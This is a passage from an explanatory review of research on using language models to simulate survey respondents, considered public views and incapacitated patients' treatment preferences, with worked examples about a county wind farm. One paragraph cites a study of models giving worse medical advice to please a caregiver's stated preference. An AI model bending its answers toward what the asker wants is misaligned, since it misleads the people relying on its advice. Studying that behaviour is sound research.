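| Qwen-72B, tuned | 14.4 | 7.6 | 6.3 | 5.9 |
| Qwen-72B, base | 9.1 | 7.1 | 6.9 | 6.0 |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B, tuned | 14.2 | 7.9 | 7.2 | 6.4 |
| LLaMA-3.2-90B, base | 8.2 | 7.1 | 6.8 | 5.8 |

The distances shrank in every model, and they shrank most in the tuned ones. Longer prompts weren't the cause, because the distances did not steadily decline when the researchers kept the attributes the same and varied the description's length from 12 to 2,050 tokens.

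Bhattacharyya and colleagues interpret the shrinkage as a loss of diversity. However, the study has no human baseline for these distances, so those in the first column could be too high rather than those in the last too low. A model given only someone's age and gender has little to use except stereotypes about age and gender, and further facts may dilute them. The distances started much higher in the tuned models than in the base models but ended about the same, which fits this explanation.

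Their second test did use human data. Simulated people predicted whether brands' social media posts would get high or low engagement, and the researchers averaged their predictions. Personas with only age and gender were right 61.8% of the time across three industries. Detailed customer profiles were right 52.7% of the time when a model wrote them and 50.7% when they were based on the brands' own target customers. Those results were hardly better than the 49.9% for a model with no persona. On marketing emails, the simple personas were right 70.0% of the time and the model-written profiles 58.6%.

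This doesn't show that detail itself does harm, because the detailed profiles described ideal customers while the simple ones covered a broader public. Accuracy also ranged from 53.8% to 63.7% when the same attributes were rewritten at different lengths, a spread as wide as the gap between simple and detailed personas. Still, the simple personas did better in all three industries and on the emails, so there is no reason to use elaborate invented profiles without testing them.

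The choice of attributes mattered too. Education improved the match with human answers most on political questions, and gender did so on moral dilemmas. Political identity and income often worsened the match when combined with other attributes. The best combination differed between models, so the pollster would need human answers to find it.

### Can a fixed persona ever be enough?

Harry and Feng (2026) argue in *Personas Are Not People* that some errors would remain however detailed the persona. Their argument is about how a person's behaviour changes with the situation. Suppose Ruth and Carl rate from 0 to 10 how willing they are to criticise the wind farm.

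| | Among friends | At a public hearing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Carl | 4 | 6 | 5 |
| Average | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The *interaction* is what remains after removing the effects of the person and the situation:

interaction = behaviour − person's average − situation's average + overall average

Ruth's interaction at the hearing is 2 − 5 − 4 + 5 = −2. Some of this may be typical of people like her. If their average interaction at hearings is −1.5, the remaining −0.5 is specific to Ruth, and the argument concerns only that part.

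1. A fixed-persona system stores one description of each person. Its output therefore depends only on that description, the situation and random noise.
2. The description contains no information about the person-specific part beyond what the person's general type and demographics already reveal. Harry and Feng call this the Key Assumption.
3. The situation in which someone is observed also contains no such information. This is the Context Exogeneity Assumption.
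4. Among people who share a type, demographics and the person-specific part, the description is unrelated to the situation. This technical condition rules out clues that appear only when the two are combined.

The simulated interaction therefore has zero covariance with the person-specific part, whichever model is used. The simulated Ruth can become quieter at hearings because women like her do, but she would match the real Ruth's own −0.5 only by chance.

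The conclusion follows from the premises, but the argument depends mostly on the second premise. That premise is plausible when the persona is a list of demographic facts, but doubtful when it is a two-hour interview. Ruth might mention in her interview that she argues with friends but never speaks at meetings. A model could use that sentence to predict how her behaviour changes between situations, even though the sentence itself stays the same. The obstacle is therefore missing information rather than the use of a fixed persona. Harry and Feng accept that a persona built from someone's behaviour in several situations would violate the assumption.

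The third premise holds when a researcher assigns situations at random, but it is weaker when people choose their own, because someone who attends a hearing may be unusually comfortable there.

Harry and Feng also show that the covariance stays small if the two assumptions are slightly wrong, but this guarantee is weak. If the description and the situation together reveal about 0.18 bits about the person-specific part, less than a fifth of the information in a coin toss, their bound allows the largest possible covariance.

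One proposal is to store several identities for each person, such as grandmother and nurse, and have a program choose one for each situation. But the program chooses based on the stored information and the situation, and a model given a fixed persona has the same inputs. The argument therefore applies to this design too, unless the stored identities include something specific to Ruth, which an ordinary persona could also include.

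Their experiments are consistent with this objection. They simulated 1,667 Reddit users who had each posted in three different forums, and scored the posts for personality automatically. Stable differences between people accounted for about 1% of the variation in the real posts, compared with 91% in the simulations with fixed personas and 29% in those with their own design. For the person-specific part, the correlation with real behaviour was 0.026 with fixed personas and 0.004 with their design, but the test couldn't reliably detect correlations below 0.04.

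The fixed personas were clearly too consistent, although the 1% may exaggerate the difference. A single post's score may mostly reflect its topic, in which case much of the person-specific part would be noise that no system could predict. Neither assumption strictly held, because the users had chosen their forums and their personas came from scores of their own posts.

A second test used a published survey of 829 Black Americans about advertisements for a clinical trial. People with high or low trust in the healthcare system liked an advertisement about blood pressure less, relative to the other advertisements, than people with neutral trust did. Fixed personas reproduced the direction of five of the six effects, but none after the researchers added one sentence naming the advertisement's theme. The researchers' own design reproduced two, fewer than the average of three expected from guessing.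 A match that depends on one sentence is poor evidence that a simulation captures how people respond to a situation.

### Fine-tuning on survey answers

Fine-tuning can supply some of the missing information. Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, trained models on 3,229 questions from the Pew Research Center. Each example contained a group, such as people who live in the American South, a question, and the share of the group that chose each option. Training reduced the *Kullback-Leibler divergence* between the real shares p and the model's probabilities q:

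loss = Σ p log (p / q), summed over the options

The KL divergence is the cross-entropy loss minus an amount the model can't change, so it too is lowest when the model's probabilities match the real shares. Training on poll results differs from pretraining mainly in the data, because a well-designed poll represents the whole group rather than mainly the people who write most.

The researchers tested the models on Pew questions about other topics and on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. The table gives Llama-3-70B's average Wasserstein distance from the real shares, so lower is better.

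| | Pew | General Social Survey |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction to answer as a member of the group | 0.209 | 0.247 |
| Even split between the options | 0.178 | 0.208 |
| Five examples, with shares written out | 0.166 | 0.182 |
| Group stated as a question and answer | 0.138 | 0.160 |
| Fine-tuned | 0.094 | 0.096 |
| Another human sample | 0.031 | 0.033 |

Fine-tuning closed 41% of the gap between the best prompt and another human sample on the Pew questions, and 50% on the General Social Survey. Instructing the model to answer as a group member did worse than assuming every option was equally popular. Having the model write out the share of the group choosing each option did better than that instruction, but worse than stating the group plainly and reading the model's probabilities for the answer letters. These results only partly support having a model describe a group rather than role-play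 a member, and none of these methods simulated members one by one.

Suh and colleagues trained their models on the full range of answers, which may explain why those models didn't lose variety as Shi and Haupt's fine-tuned simulations of philosophers did. But the share of a group that gave each answer doesn't show how any one person answered two different questions, so a model trained on those shares can't learn from them whether Ruth's neighbours who oppose wind farms also oppose solar farms.

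### Training on whole questionnaires

Huang, Li and Shao (2026), in *Simulating Respondents, Not Single Questions*, address this by training two models. The first predicts the share of people who choose each answer to a single question. The second learns from real people's complete questionnaires to predict each answer from the person's background and other answers. The second model then generates complete questionnaires, and a program adjusts how often each one appears until the share choosing each answer matches the first model's prediction.

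Suppose the second model's simulated residents are too favourable to both wind and solar farms, and the first model predicts 50% support for each.

| Wind farm, solar farm | Before the adjustment | After |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, yes | 50% | 39.7% |
| Yes, no | 10% | 10.3% |
| No, yes | 10% | 10.3% |
| No, no | 30% | 39.7% |

The program lowers support for each project from 60% to 50% by multiplying a questionnaire's weight by 0.77 for every "yes" and then rescaling the weights. It never edits an answer, so the link between the two views remains. The *odds ratio*, the product of the shares of the two matching combinations of answers divided by the product of the shares of the two mixed ones, is 15 before and after.

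In the hardest test on the European Social Survey, both the countries and the questions were new to the models. The table shows errors for a 9-billion-parameter version of Qwen. The last column uses *Cronbach's alpha*, a measure of how strongly answers to related questions rise and fall together.

| | Single questions | Sets of related questions | Cronbach's alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 0.078 | 0.141 | 0.470 |
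| Trained on single questions | 0.038 | 0.061 | 0.378 |
| Trained to answer in a fixed order | 0.054 | 0.075 | 0.099 |
| Two models combined | 0.038 | 0.045 | 0.078 |

The combined method was as accurate as single-question training and matched people's combinations of answers much better. In an easier test with familiar countries, it closed 83% of the gap to another human sample on sets of related questions. It also worked with questionnaires from only 1,000 people.

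However, each set contained a few questions about the same value or skill, so the test didn't show whether answers about unrelated issues, such as climate policy and veterans' care, are connected to the right degree. Bang and colleagues tried to loosen that connection with latent predispositions. The method also barely improved estimates of how much groups differ, such as older and younger people. Its average error was 0.164, compared with 0.169 for single-question training. Because Huang and colleagues compared populations, a set of answers could be believable without matching Ruth's.

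### Correcting the estimate with a human sample

All these corrections aim to make simulated people more like real ones. Researchers often check the result against one human study and then trust the simulation on related questions. Hullman and colleagues call this *heuristic validation* and argue that it can't support a firm conclusion about people. The model may have seen the first study in training, and its errors may be related to what the researcher is studying. In a demonstration they cite, labels from a language model were 90% accurate, yet an analysis based on them was off by about 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

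Heuristic validation is good enough for exploration, such as finding confusing questions or choosing which messages to test on people first, but it is likely to produce false leads. In a replication of 156 experiments that Hullman and colleagues discuss, language models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant in people.

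*Statistical calibration* accepts that the simulation is wrong and measures the error. One version, *prediction-powered inference*, needs a sample of real people, simulations of the same people, and simulations of many others from the same population:

estimate = real average − λ × (simulated average for the same people − simulated average for the others)

Suppose the pollster telephones 100 randomly chosen residents and 40% support the wind farm. The simulation predicts 55% support among these 100 people and 58% among 10,000 others. With λ = 0.3, the estimate is 40 − 0.3 × (55 − 58) = 40.9%. The simulation overstates support by about 15 points, but this error affects both simulated averages and cancels out. The remaining difference suggests that the 100 people were slightly less favourable than the county, so the method raises the estimate. The pollster chooses λ to make the estimate as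 precise as possible, and λ is near zero if the simulation is useless.

This justifies a claim about the county, with a confidence interval, even if the model is badly biased. It requires that the human sample represents the population, that the model was not trained on that sample, and that both samples are reasonably large. Even then, the guarantee applies to how the method performs over many samples, so any single estimate may still be off.

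The gain in precision is usually small. If real and simulated answers have a correlation of ρ and simulated answers are unlimited, n real people give the same precision as n / (1 − ρ²) real people would without simulation. At the correlation of about 0.20 that Peng and colleagues found for digital twins, 100 people give the precision of 104. In one study that Hullman and colleagues cite, adding 100,000 simulated decisions about moral dilemmas to 10,000 human ones gave the precision of at most 11,275 human decisions. In another, the gain reached 14%.

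Calibration also doesn't change the simulated people. The pollster may have an excellent estimate of support in the county even though the simulated Ruth still gives a speech about big government. The method needs real answers to the same question from the population being simulated, so it can't correct a simulation of the dead or of opinions nobody has formed yet.

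## What happens when a simulation is used to infer considered views?

Statistical calibration can correct a simulated poll only if some real people have answered the question. Suppose the pollster wants to know what Ruth's county would think of the wind farm after months of study, but nobody there has studied it. The pollster could simulate each resident, give the simulated residents reports on wells, noise and electricity prices, let them argue, and treat their final vote as the county's considered view.

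That inference depends on four premises.

1. Starting point: the simulated residents begin with the views the real residents hold.
2. Change: evidence and arguments change those views as they would change the real residents' views.
3. Stopping point: the simulation stops where the real residents would stop.
4. Independence: the asker's own wishes don't steer the result.

If one of these is false, the final count may still be right, but only by luck.

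### Checking the premises

Simulations often start with the wrong opinions. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, simulated Europeans' answers correlated at less than 0.3 with those of the people they represented. The pollster can partly fix this by surveying the residents first and adding each person's opinion to their persona. But the persona still lacks Ruth's reason for opposing the wind farm. A report on groundwater should change her mind if she believes that turbines poison wells, but not if she objects because she loves the ridge. A model given only her opinion has to supply a reason, which largely determines how her simulated view changes on reflection.

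The evidence on how well models simulate changes of opinion is mixed. Models predicted fairly well which messages would move Americans' opinions on federal spending, but the simulated shifts were several times too large. These exaggerated shifts cancel out only if the arguments on each side are balanced. Suppose each argument moves real residents' ratings by 3 points and simulated residents' ratings by 19, and that the effects add up. With five arguments on each side, neither group's ratings change overall. With six arguments for the wind farm and four against, the real residents move 6 points towards it and the simulated residents move 38.

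A simulation also stops reflecting after the number of rounds the pollster chose, whereas a person stops when she is satisfied, tired or no longer learning anything that matters to her. To find out whether a simulation stops where the person would, researchers would need real people who had deliberated for as long as they wanted. Park and colleagues questioned their participants again after two weeks, but didn't ask them to deliberate in between.

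Independence is hard to guarantee because the asker writes the personas and the question, and now also chooses what the simulated residents read and in what order. *When Pleasing the User Compromises Care* (2026) concerns medical advice, but its design could test part of this problem. A caregiver asks a model to help choose between two courses of action. The clinical facts stay the same, while the caregiver expresses no preference, a preference for the recommended action, or a preference for the inferior one. The study also varies how the caregiver communicates, which separates the effect of tone from the effect of the request. The pollster could likewise tell the model that they hope for support, that they hope for opposition, or neither, and compare the final counts.

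### How a correct total can hide two errors

Suppose that 60 of 100 residents hold view A and 40 hold view B. On reflection, 20% of those who hold A switch to B, and 5% of those who hold B switch to A. Twelve people leave A and two join it, so each view ends up with 50 residents.

One simulator applies the right rule but starts everyone at A, the typical view for the persona. It moves a fifth of them, 20 people, to B and ends at 80–20. Another simulator also starts everyone at A, but its assistant training biases it towards B, so it moves half of them and ends at 50–50, the correct total.

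| | Real residents | Wrong start | Wrong start and a bias towards B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold A at first | 60 | 100 | 100 |
| Hold B at first | 40 | 0 | 0 |
| Move from A to B | 12 | 20 | 50 |
| Move from B to A | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Hold A at the end | 50 | 80 | 50 |
| Hold B at the end | 50 | 20 | 50 |

A pollster who saw only the last two rows would choose the simulator with two errors over the one with a single error. But the simulator with two errors misrepresents the county in other ways. Of the real residents who end at B, 38 held that view all along, while all the simulated residents who end there switched to it. If the simulator chooses at random which residents switch, it gives only about half of the residents the view they would really reach, which is no better than chance.

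The example also shows why the stopping point matters. The next table gives the number of residents who hold A after each round of applying the correct rule.

| Rounds of reflection | Correct start | Everyone starts at A |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 100 |
| 1 | 50 | 80 |
| 2 | 42.5 | 65 |
| 3 | 36.9 | 53.8 |
| Very many | 20 | 20 |

The majority favours A before reflection and B after two rounds, so the pollster's choice of when to stop can determine the result. The gap between the two columns also shrinks by a quarter each round, and eventually the starting point makes no difference. A long enough run would therefore seem to erase the error of a simulator that flattens people.

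However, the improvement depends on the generous assumptions that the rule is right and that it applies equally to everyone. After many rounds, the total depends only on the rule, so errors in the rule matter most. If half of those holding A moved to B in each round, A would end with 9 supporters instead of 20. The simulation would then reflect the model's assumptions about which arguments persuade people, and very little of what this county's residents believed.

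To check for such errors, the pollster has to record who changed their mind as well as the total. A small group of real residents could answer before and after reading the same reports. If 20% of the real group and 50% of the simulated group move from A to B, the pollster knows the rule is wrong, even if both groups finish evenly split.

### Why coherence is no sign of reflection

People who reflect as Rawls described revise their judgments and principles until the two are consistent. A pollster might therefore take consistent answers as a sign that the simulated residents have thought the matter through.

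But Bang and colleagues found that simulated people are too consistent even before they reflect on anything. Suppose the correlation between views on wind farms and taxes is 0.16 among real residents and would rise to 0.25 after they had studied both. If the simulated residents start at 0.64 without any reflection and stay there, they look more reflective than the real residents at every stage.

High correlations between opinions across a population also differ from coherence within one person's views. Ruth may oppose the wind farm because of the ridge and want stricter rules for banks because a bank once cheated her sister. Those views are coherent, but they lower the correlation between issues because few other Republicans combine them. Further reflection might move her even further from her party's usual positions. A simulation that replaced her opinions with the party's would make the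 simulated public more predictable but remove the reasons that made her views coherent.

Professional philosophers, who have reflected a great deal, disagree with one another considerably more than their simulated counterparts do, and Shi and Haupt conclude that there is no expert consensus for AI systems to converge on. Philosophers may disagree more than other reflective people would, because they build careers by defending distinctive positions. Still, their disagreement is some evidence against treating agreement among simulated people as the natural result of careful thought.

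A better test is to check what causes each change. The pollster could give some simulated residents a report showing that the wells are safe, and others an equally long report on an unrelated subject. Residents who opposed the turbines because of the wells should change their minds only after the first report, and those who opposed them because of the ridge should not change after either. If both groups change equally, the model is probably responding to the tone of the material or to the request to reconsider. This test can reveal a failure, but passing it doesn't show that the real residents would have changed in the same way.

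### Does one person have a single considered view?

The four premises assume that Ruth's reflection leads somewhere in particular. Several philosophers have questioned this.

In 1994, the philosopher David Sobel examined theories that define what is good for a person as what she would want for herself if she were fully informed. To compare lives fairly, she would have to know what each is like from the inside. She could experience them one after another, but each would affect how she experienced the next. Or she could forget each life before starting another and remember them all at the end. Sobel doubted that this would put her in a position to make a judgment she could trust.

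Connie Rosati made a related objection in 1995. What a life is like depends on the character and outlook of the person who lives it, so an adviser able to appreciate every possible life might have to be very different from the person she advises. Ruth could then reasonably ask why the adviser's preferences should count as her own.

In his 2021 essay "On the Limits of Idealized Values", Joe Carlsmith considers the many ways a person's attitudes could be idealised. These ways may lead to different results, and her present attitudes may not settle which one is right. If they don't, she has to choose, and that choice already expresses the kind of values the procedure was supposed to discover.

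Something as ordinary as the order of Ruth's experiences could affect her conclusion. She might spend the spring with people whose farms survive on payments from wind companies, and then study what turbines do to ridges like hers, or she might do these in reverse. She would learn the same facts either way, but what she came to care about first might change how she interpreted the rest. If she supported the wind farm in one case and opposed it in the other, it would not be obvious which position to report as her considered view.

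A simulation that returns one answer does not show this possibility. The pollster could run it many times with the reports in different orders and publish the full range of results. However, the order of the answer options alone can change a language model's answers, so the range might reflect the model's sensitivity to order instead of how many conclusions Ruth could reach.

These objections don't rule out every inference. If Ruth opposes the wind farm only because of the false story about the wells, almost any reasonable way of informing her will correct the error. Yudkowsky's proposal acts only where people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, and a cautious pollster could similarly report only conclusions that stay the same across many ways of informing people. Sobel's and Rosati's arguments are much weaker when the person needs to learn a single fact that she would readily accept than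 when her informed self would be very different from her actual one.

### Is the missing variation only noise?

A defender of simulation has a strong reply to the complaint about flattening. People misread questions, answer in a hurry and change their minds for no reason, and a considered view should be free of such accidents. When a model gives everyone with the same profile the same answer, it may be removing that noise and leaving what those people would say if they were paying attention.

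Retest data allow a check. Suppose an answer consists only of the average for a person's profile and random noise. When she answers again, the average is the same and the noise is new, so only the average makes her two answers similar. Across the population, therefore,

correlation between two answers by the same person = variance between profiles / total variance

In the European data, the profile explained 0.192 of the variance in people's answers. If the rest were noise, the answers of people asked twice would correlate at only about 0.19.

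That survey didn't measure the correlation, but other studies have measured it for other questions.

| | Correlation between two answers by the same person |
|---|---|
| European attitudes, if all remaining variation is noise | 0.19 |
| Economic games, two weeks apart | 0.44 |
| Choices between life stories, four weeks apart | 0.49 |
| American policy opinions, strong partisans, ten days apart | 0.65 |
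| American policy opinions, independents, ten days apart | 0.75 |

The surveys differ in country, subject and the time between answers, so we can't assume that any of these figures applies to the European questions. Some people may also remember their first answer and repeat it, which would make the correlation too high. But Bang and colleagues treat retest reliability as a lower limit because it also falls when people change their opinions. Even the lowest measured value is more than twice what the noise explanation predicts. If the European figure were 0.49, lasting individual differences would make up about 0.30 of the variance (0.49 − 0.19), which is more than the whole profile explains.

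Some of the variation between occasions is noise, and a simulation that removed only the noise would be an improvement. But the variation may also contain useful information. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a 1992 account by John Zaller and Stanley Feldman in which people hold several competing considerations and answer from whichever come to mind. Ruth might oppose the wind farm on Monday, when she is thinking of the ridge, and support it on Friday, when she is thinking of the school budget. A statistician would count the difference as noise, but someone inferring her considered view would want to know both considerations, because she would have to weigh them on reflection.

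A stable view isn't necessarily a considered one either. Ruth may repeat the story about the wells for twenty years without reflecting on it. The retest data show that when a model flattens individuals, it loses lasting facts about them, but not which of those facts would still hold if the people were better informed.

### Choosing between two lives

The 0.49 figure comes from the best evidence that models can predict what people in general value. Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, 2026) showed Americans pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The stories described a person's work, family, hobbies and death. The researchers varied details such as income, age at death and hardship at work. Their main analysis used 29,748 choices by 2,907 people, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 chose between the same pairs. The model answered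 before the human results were public, so it could not have copied them.

| | Another person | GPT-5.4, answering directly | GPT-5.4, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with a random person's choice | 0.22 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Correlation with its own repeated choice | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.88 |

GPT-5.4 predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. A model can do this without any insight into the individual, by always picking the majority's choice. If 80% of people prefer one life, always picking that life matches a random person 80% of the time, while two random people agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Giving the typical answer therefore helps with this kind of prediction, though it is a fault when a model is meant to represent individuals.

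The study also allows a cleaner test of the noise argument, because both correlations come from the same survey. If people differed only through noise, two people would agree with each other as closely as one person agrees with herself. But the correlation is 0.22 between two people and 0.49 between one person's own answers.

Abdel Haq and colleagues used this gap to separate noise from real disagreement. They estimate that people's choices on an average pair of stories split 71–29, and would split 80–20 without noise. A simulator that moved the split from 71–29 to 80–20 would be removing noise, as the defender of flattening hopes, but one that moved it to 100–0 would also erase the fifth of people who really prefer the other life.

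GPT-5.4 identified the majority's preference in an estimated 86% of pairs when it answered directly and 92% when it reasoned first. Both estimates have margins of error of more than 20 points, and the data are also compatible with perfect identification.

The model matched people less well on how much income to give up for a longer life. When GPT-5.4 answered directly, it gave up about 45% more income for extra years than people did, though this difference could be due to chance. When it reasoned first, it gave up more than twice as much as people did. Reasoning improved the prediction of choices but made this trade-off less like people's. This is a reason for caution about treating a model's longer reasoning as a substitute for a person's reflection, but it doesn't prove that the reasoning was wrong. People typically spent only about two minutes on each pair, and they might value longevity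 more after thinking about it for a month. The study had no such group for comparison.

The order of the stories also affected the model's choices. People slightly favoured whichever story came first, while GPT-5.4, answering directly, favoured the second about five times as strongly. Showing each pair in both orders would be a sensible precaution.

The researchers then gave the model each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children, and in another version also their answers to eight questions about attitudes such as willingness to take risks. Neither addition meaningfully improved the results. The study therefore supports using a model to estimate which of two lives most Americans would choose, but not which one Ruth would choose. The researchers say they can't establish that a model predicts the choices of specific individuals.

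### Predicting what a patient would want

Hospitals face a similar problem when a patient can't speak for herself. In many countries, relatives are expected to make the decision the patient would have made, a standard called *substituted judgment*. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates this into a factual question, what the patient would decide now if she could, and a moral claim, that her doctors should act on the answer. A prediction can help only with the factual question.

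*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) describes a 26-year-old woman, S, whose heart stops. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial nutrition. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted.

An earlier proposal would predict S's wishes from surveys of people with similar characteristics. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* dates the idea to 2007 and Annette Rid and David Wendler's formal proposal to 2014. Critics objected that this would treat S as a typical young woman and ignore her own reasons. Earp and colleagues therefore propose a personalised version, P4, which would fine-tune a language model on material such as her emails, medical records and answers to questionnaires. It would predict which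 treatment she would want, how she would want others to make the decision, and how strongly she held these preferences. It might predict that S would want to continue treatment even if most women like her would not.

P4's target is closer to the patient's existing values than to a view she would reach after years of study. The model still has to get those values right and apply them to a situation she may never have considered.

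### How accurate relatives are

The obvious comparison is with the people who make these decisions now. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* describes a review of 16 studies with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the relatives or others who would decide for them. Patients said what they would want in hypothetical emergencies, and the surrogates predicted their answers. *Promoting advance planning for health care and research among older adults* reports that these surrogates were right 68% of the time overall, 79% when the scenario involved the patient's current health, and 58% when it involved dementia. A later review, *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, found a median accuracy of 71%, with results ranging from 33% to 100%.

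A high rate of agreement is again possible without knowledge of the individual. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 patient-surrogate pairs about treatment for a stroke. Surrogates correctly predicted whether the patient would want a clot-dissolving drug 96% of the time, but 97.5% of patients wanted it, so predicting "yes" for everyone would have been more accurate. Agreement beyond chance, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.18 for this question and −0.02 for whether the patient would join a certain kind of clinical trial.

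*I Wish I Knew* reports that earlier conversations about end-of-life care don't reliably make surrogates more accurate, but the dementia review includes a 1994 study in which surrogates who had discussed the patient's preferences were considerably more accurate.

### Newer tests of prediction

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested three statistical models on data from 1,811 people in Switzerland. One used demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and the third also used information about personal preferences. All three predicted whether someone would want resuscitation better than the person's partner did, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%. None of them was a language model, so the result supports computerised prediction in general but not P4's use of emails and personal writing. Judging how much information about individuals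 improved the predictions would also require the accuracy of predicting the most common answer for everyone.

Two studies by Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether GPT-4, an older language model, could predict a person's choices from earlier ones. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, they gave it 28 of a cancer patient's choices between treatments, and it predicted 20 more with about 70% accuracy. With only five earlier choices, its accuracy was 53%, hardly better than chance. In *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, which used choices between donor kidneys, its accuracy was 75.5% with one earlier choice and 80.0% with five, so most of that accuracy didn't depend on knowing much about the individual.

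The patients in both studies were synthetic, generated from real patients' answers. In the kidney study, a statistical formula produced each patient's choices using fixed weights for waiting time and kidney function. Real patients may weigh these things differently from one day to the next, or care about something the formula omits. The studies therefore show that GPT-4 can pick up a regular pattern of choices from examples. This is useful, but easier than predicting what S would want.

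### Unnecessary or unhelpful?

Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, argues that a personalised predictor fails whether or not the patient left relevant evidence. If the patient once wrote to her sister about life support, her family should read that message, with its date and context. Fine-tuning would blend it into the model's parameters, where a joke counts as much as a serious statement. If she left nothing relevant, the model will rely on what it learned from other people's writing and express their views in her style. Her family couldn't tell whether a prediction was based on what she wrote about life support or on other people's views.

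The second half of this argument fits the evidence on imitations of philosophers and researchers, where a convincing style was a poor guide to content. The first half is less secure, because people often leave indirect evidence of views they never stated. S may have left dozens of remarks about independence, pain and her grandmother's illness, none of which settles the question. The interviews in the study by Park and colleagues likewise contained clues to many more survey answers than participants gave directly. A predictor might combine many weak clues better than a distressed relative could. Marchegiani could reply that the family still cannot see how the predictor combined them.

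Her alternative is a program that searches the patient's writing and shows the family relevant passages word for word, sorted into those for and against a treatment. This removes the risk of invented opinions, but the family still has to interpret the passages, and the program's choice of passages can also slant the result.

Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) answer these and other critics in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*. They regard sensitivity to wording and reliance on the original training text as technical problems that researchers can test for and reduce. They also suggest that the predictor could give reasons for its predictions, for example by citing an email in which a patient said he would never want to live without being able to communicate. That example partly supports Marchegiani, since the email would be at least as informative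 without the predictor.

They concede that nobody can fully check a prediction about a patient who has lost the ability to decide. She can't confirm it at the time and may die. If she recovers, the illness may have changed her so much that her answer no longer shows what she would have said before. Researchers can compare how well predictors and relatives guess healthy people's answers to hypothetical questions, or the answers patients gave shortly before losing capacity, but both methods are approximations.

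Earp and colleagues argue that patient preference predictors should be held to the same standard as relatives, who can't offer certainty either. This is a fair reply to critics who demand perfect accuracy. It is less convincing as a case for building the system, because a predictor only as accurate as relatives would still bring drawbacks and risks, including access to private messages. Earp and colleagues accept that the strongest case would require predictors to be clearly more accurate than relatives. According to *Patient preference predictors revisited*, no hospital had adopted one in the 18 years after the original proposal.

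Some newer proposals involve patients while they can still answer for themselves. NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)* describes a system under development in Singapore that works through scenarios with a patient and records how her priorities change between them. Other researchers, whom Earp and colleagues cite, suggest using P4 to draft a patient's written instructions for future care, which she can then correct and approve. She would therefore do the reflecting herself. But her approval would show only what she endorses at the time, and people are often poor at predicting what they will want once they are ill.
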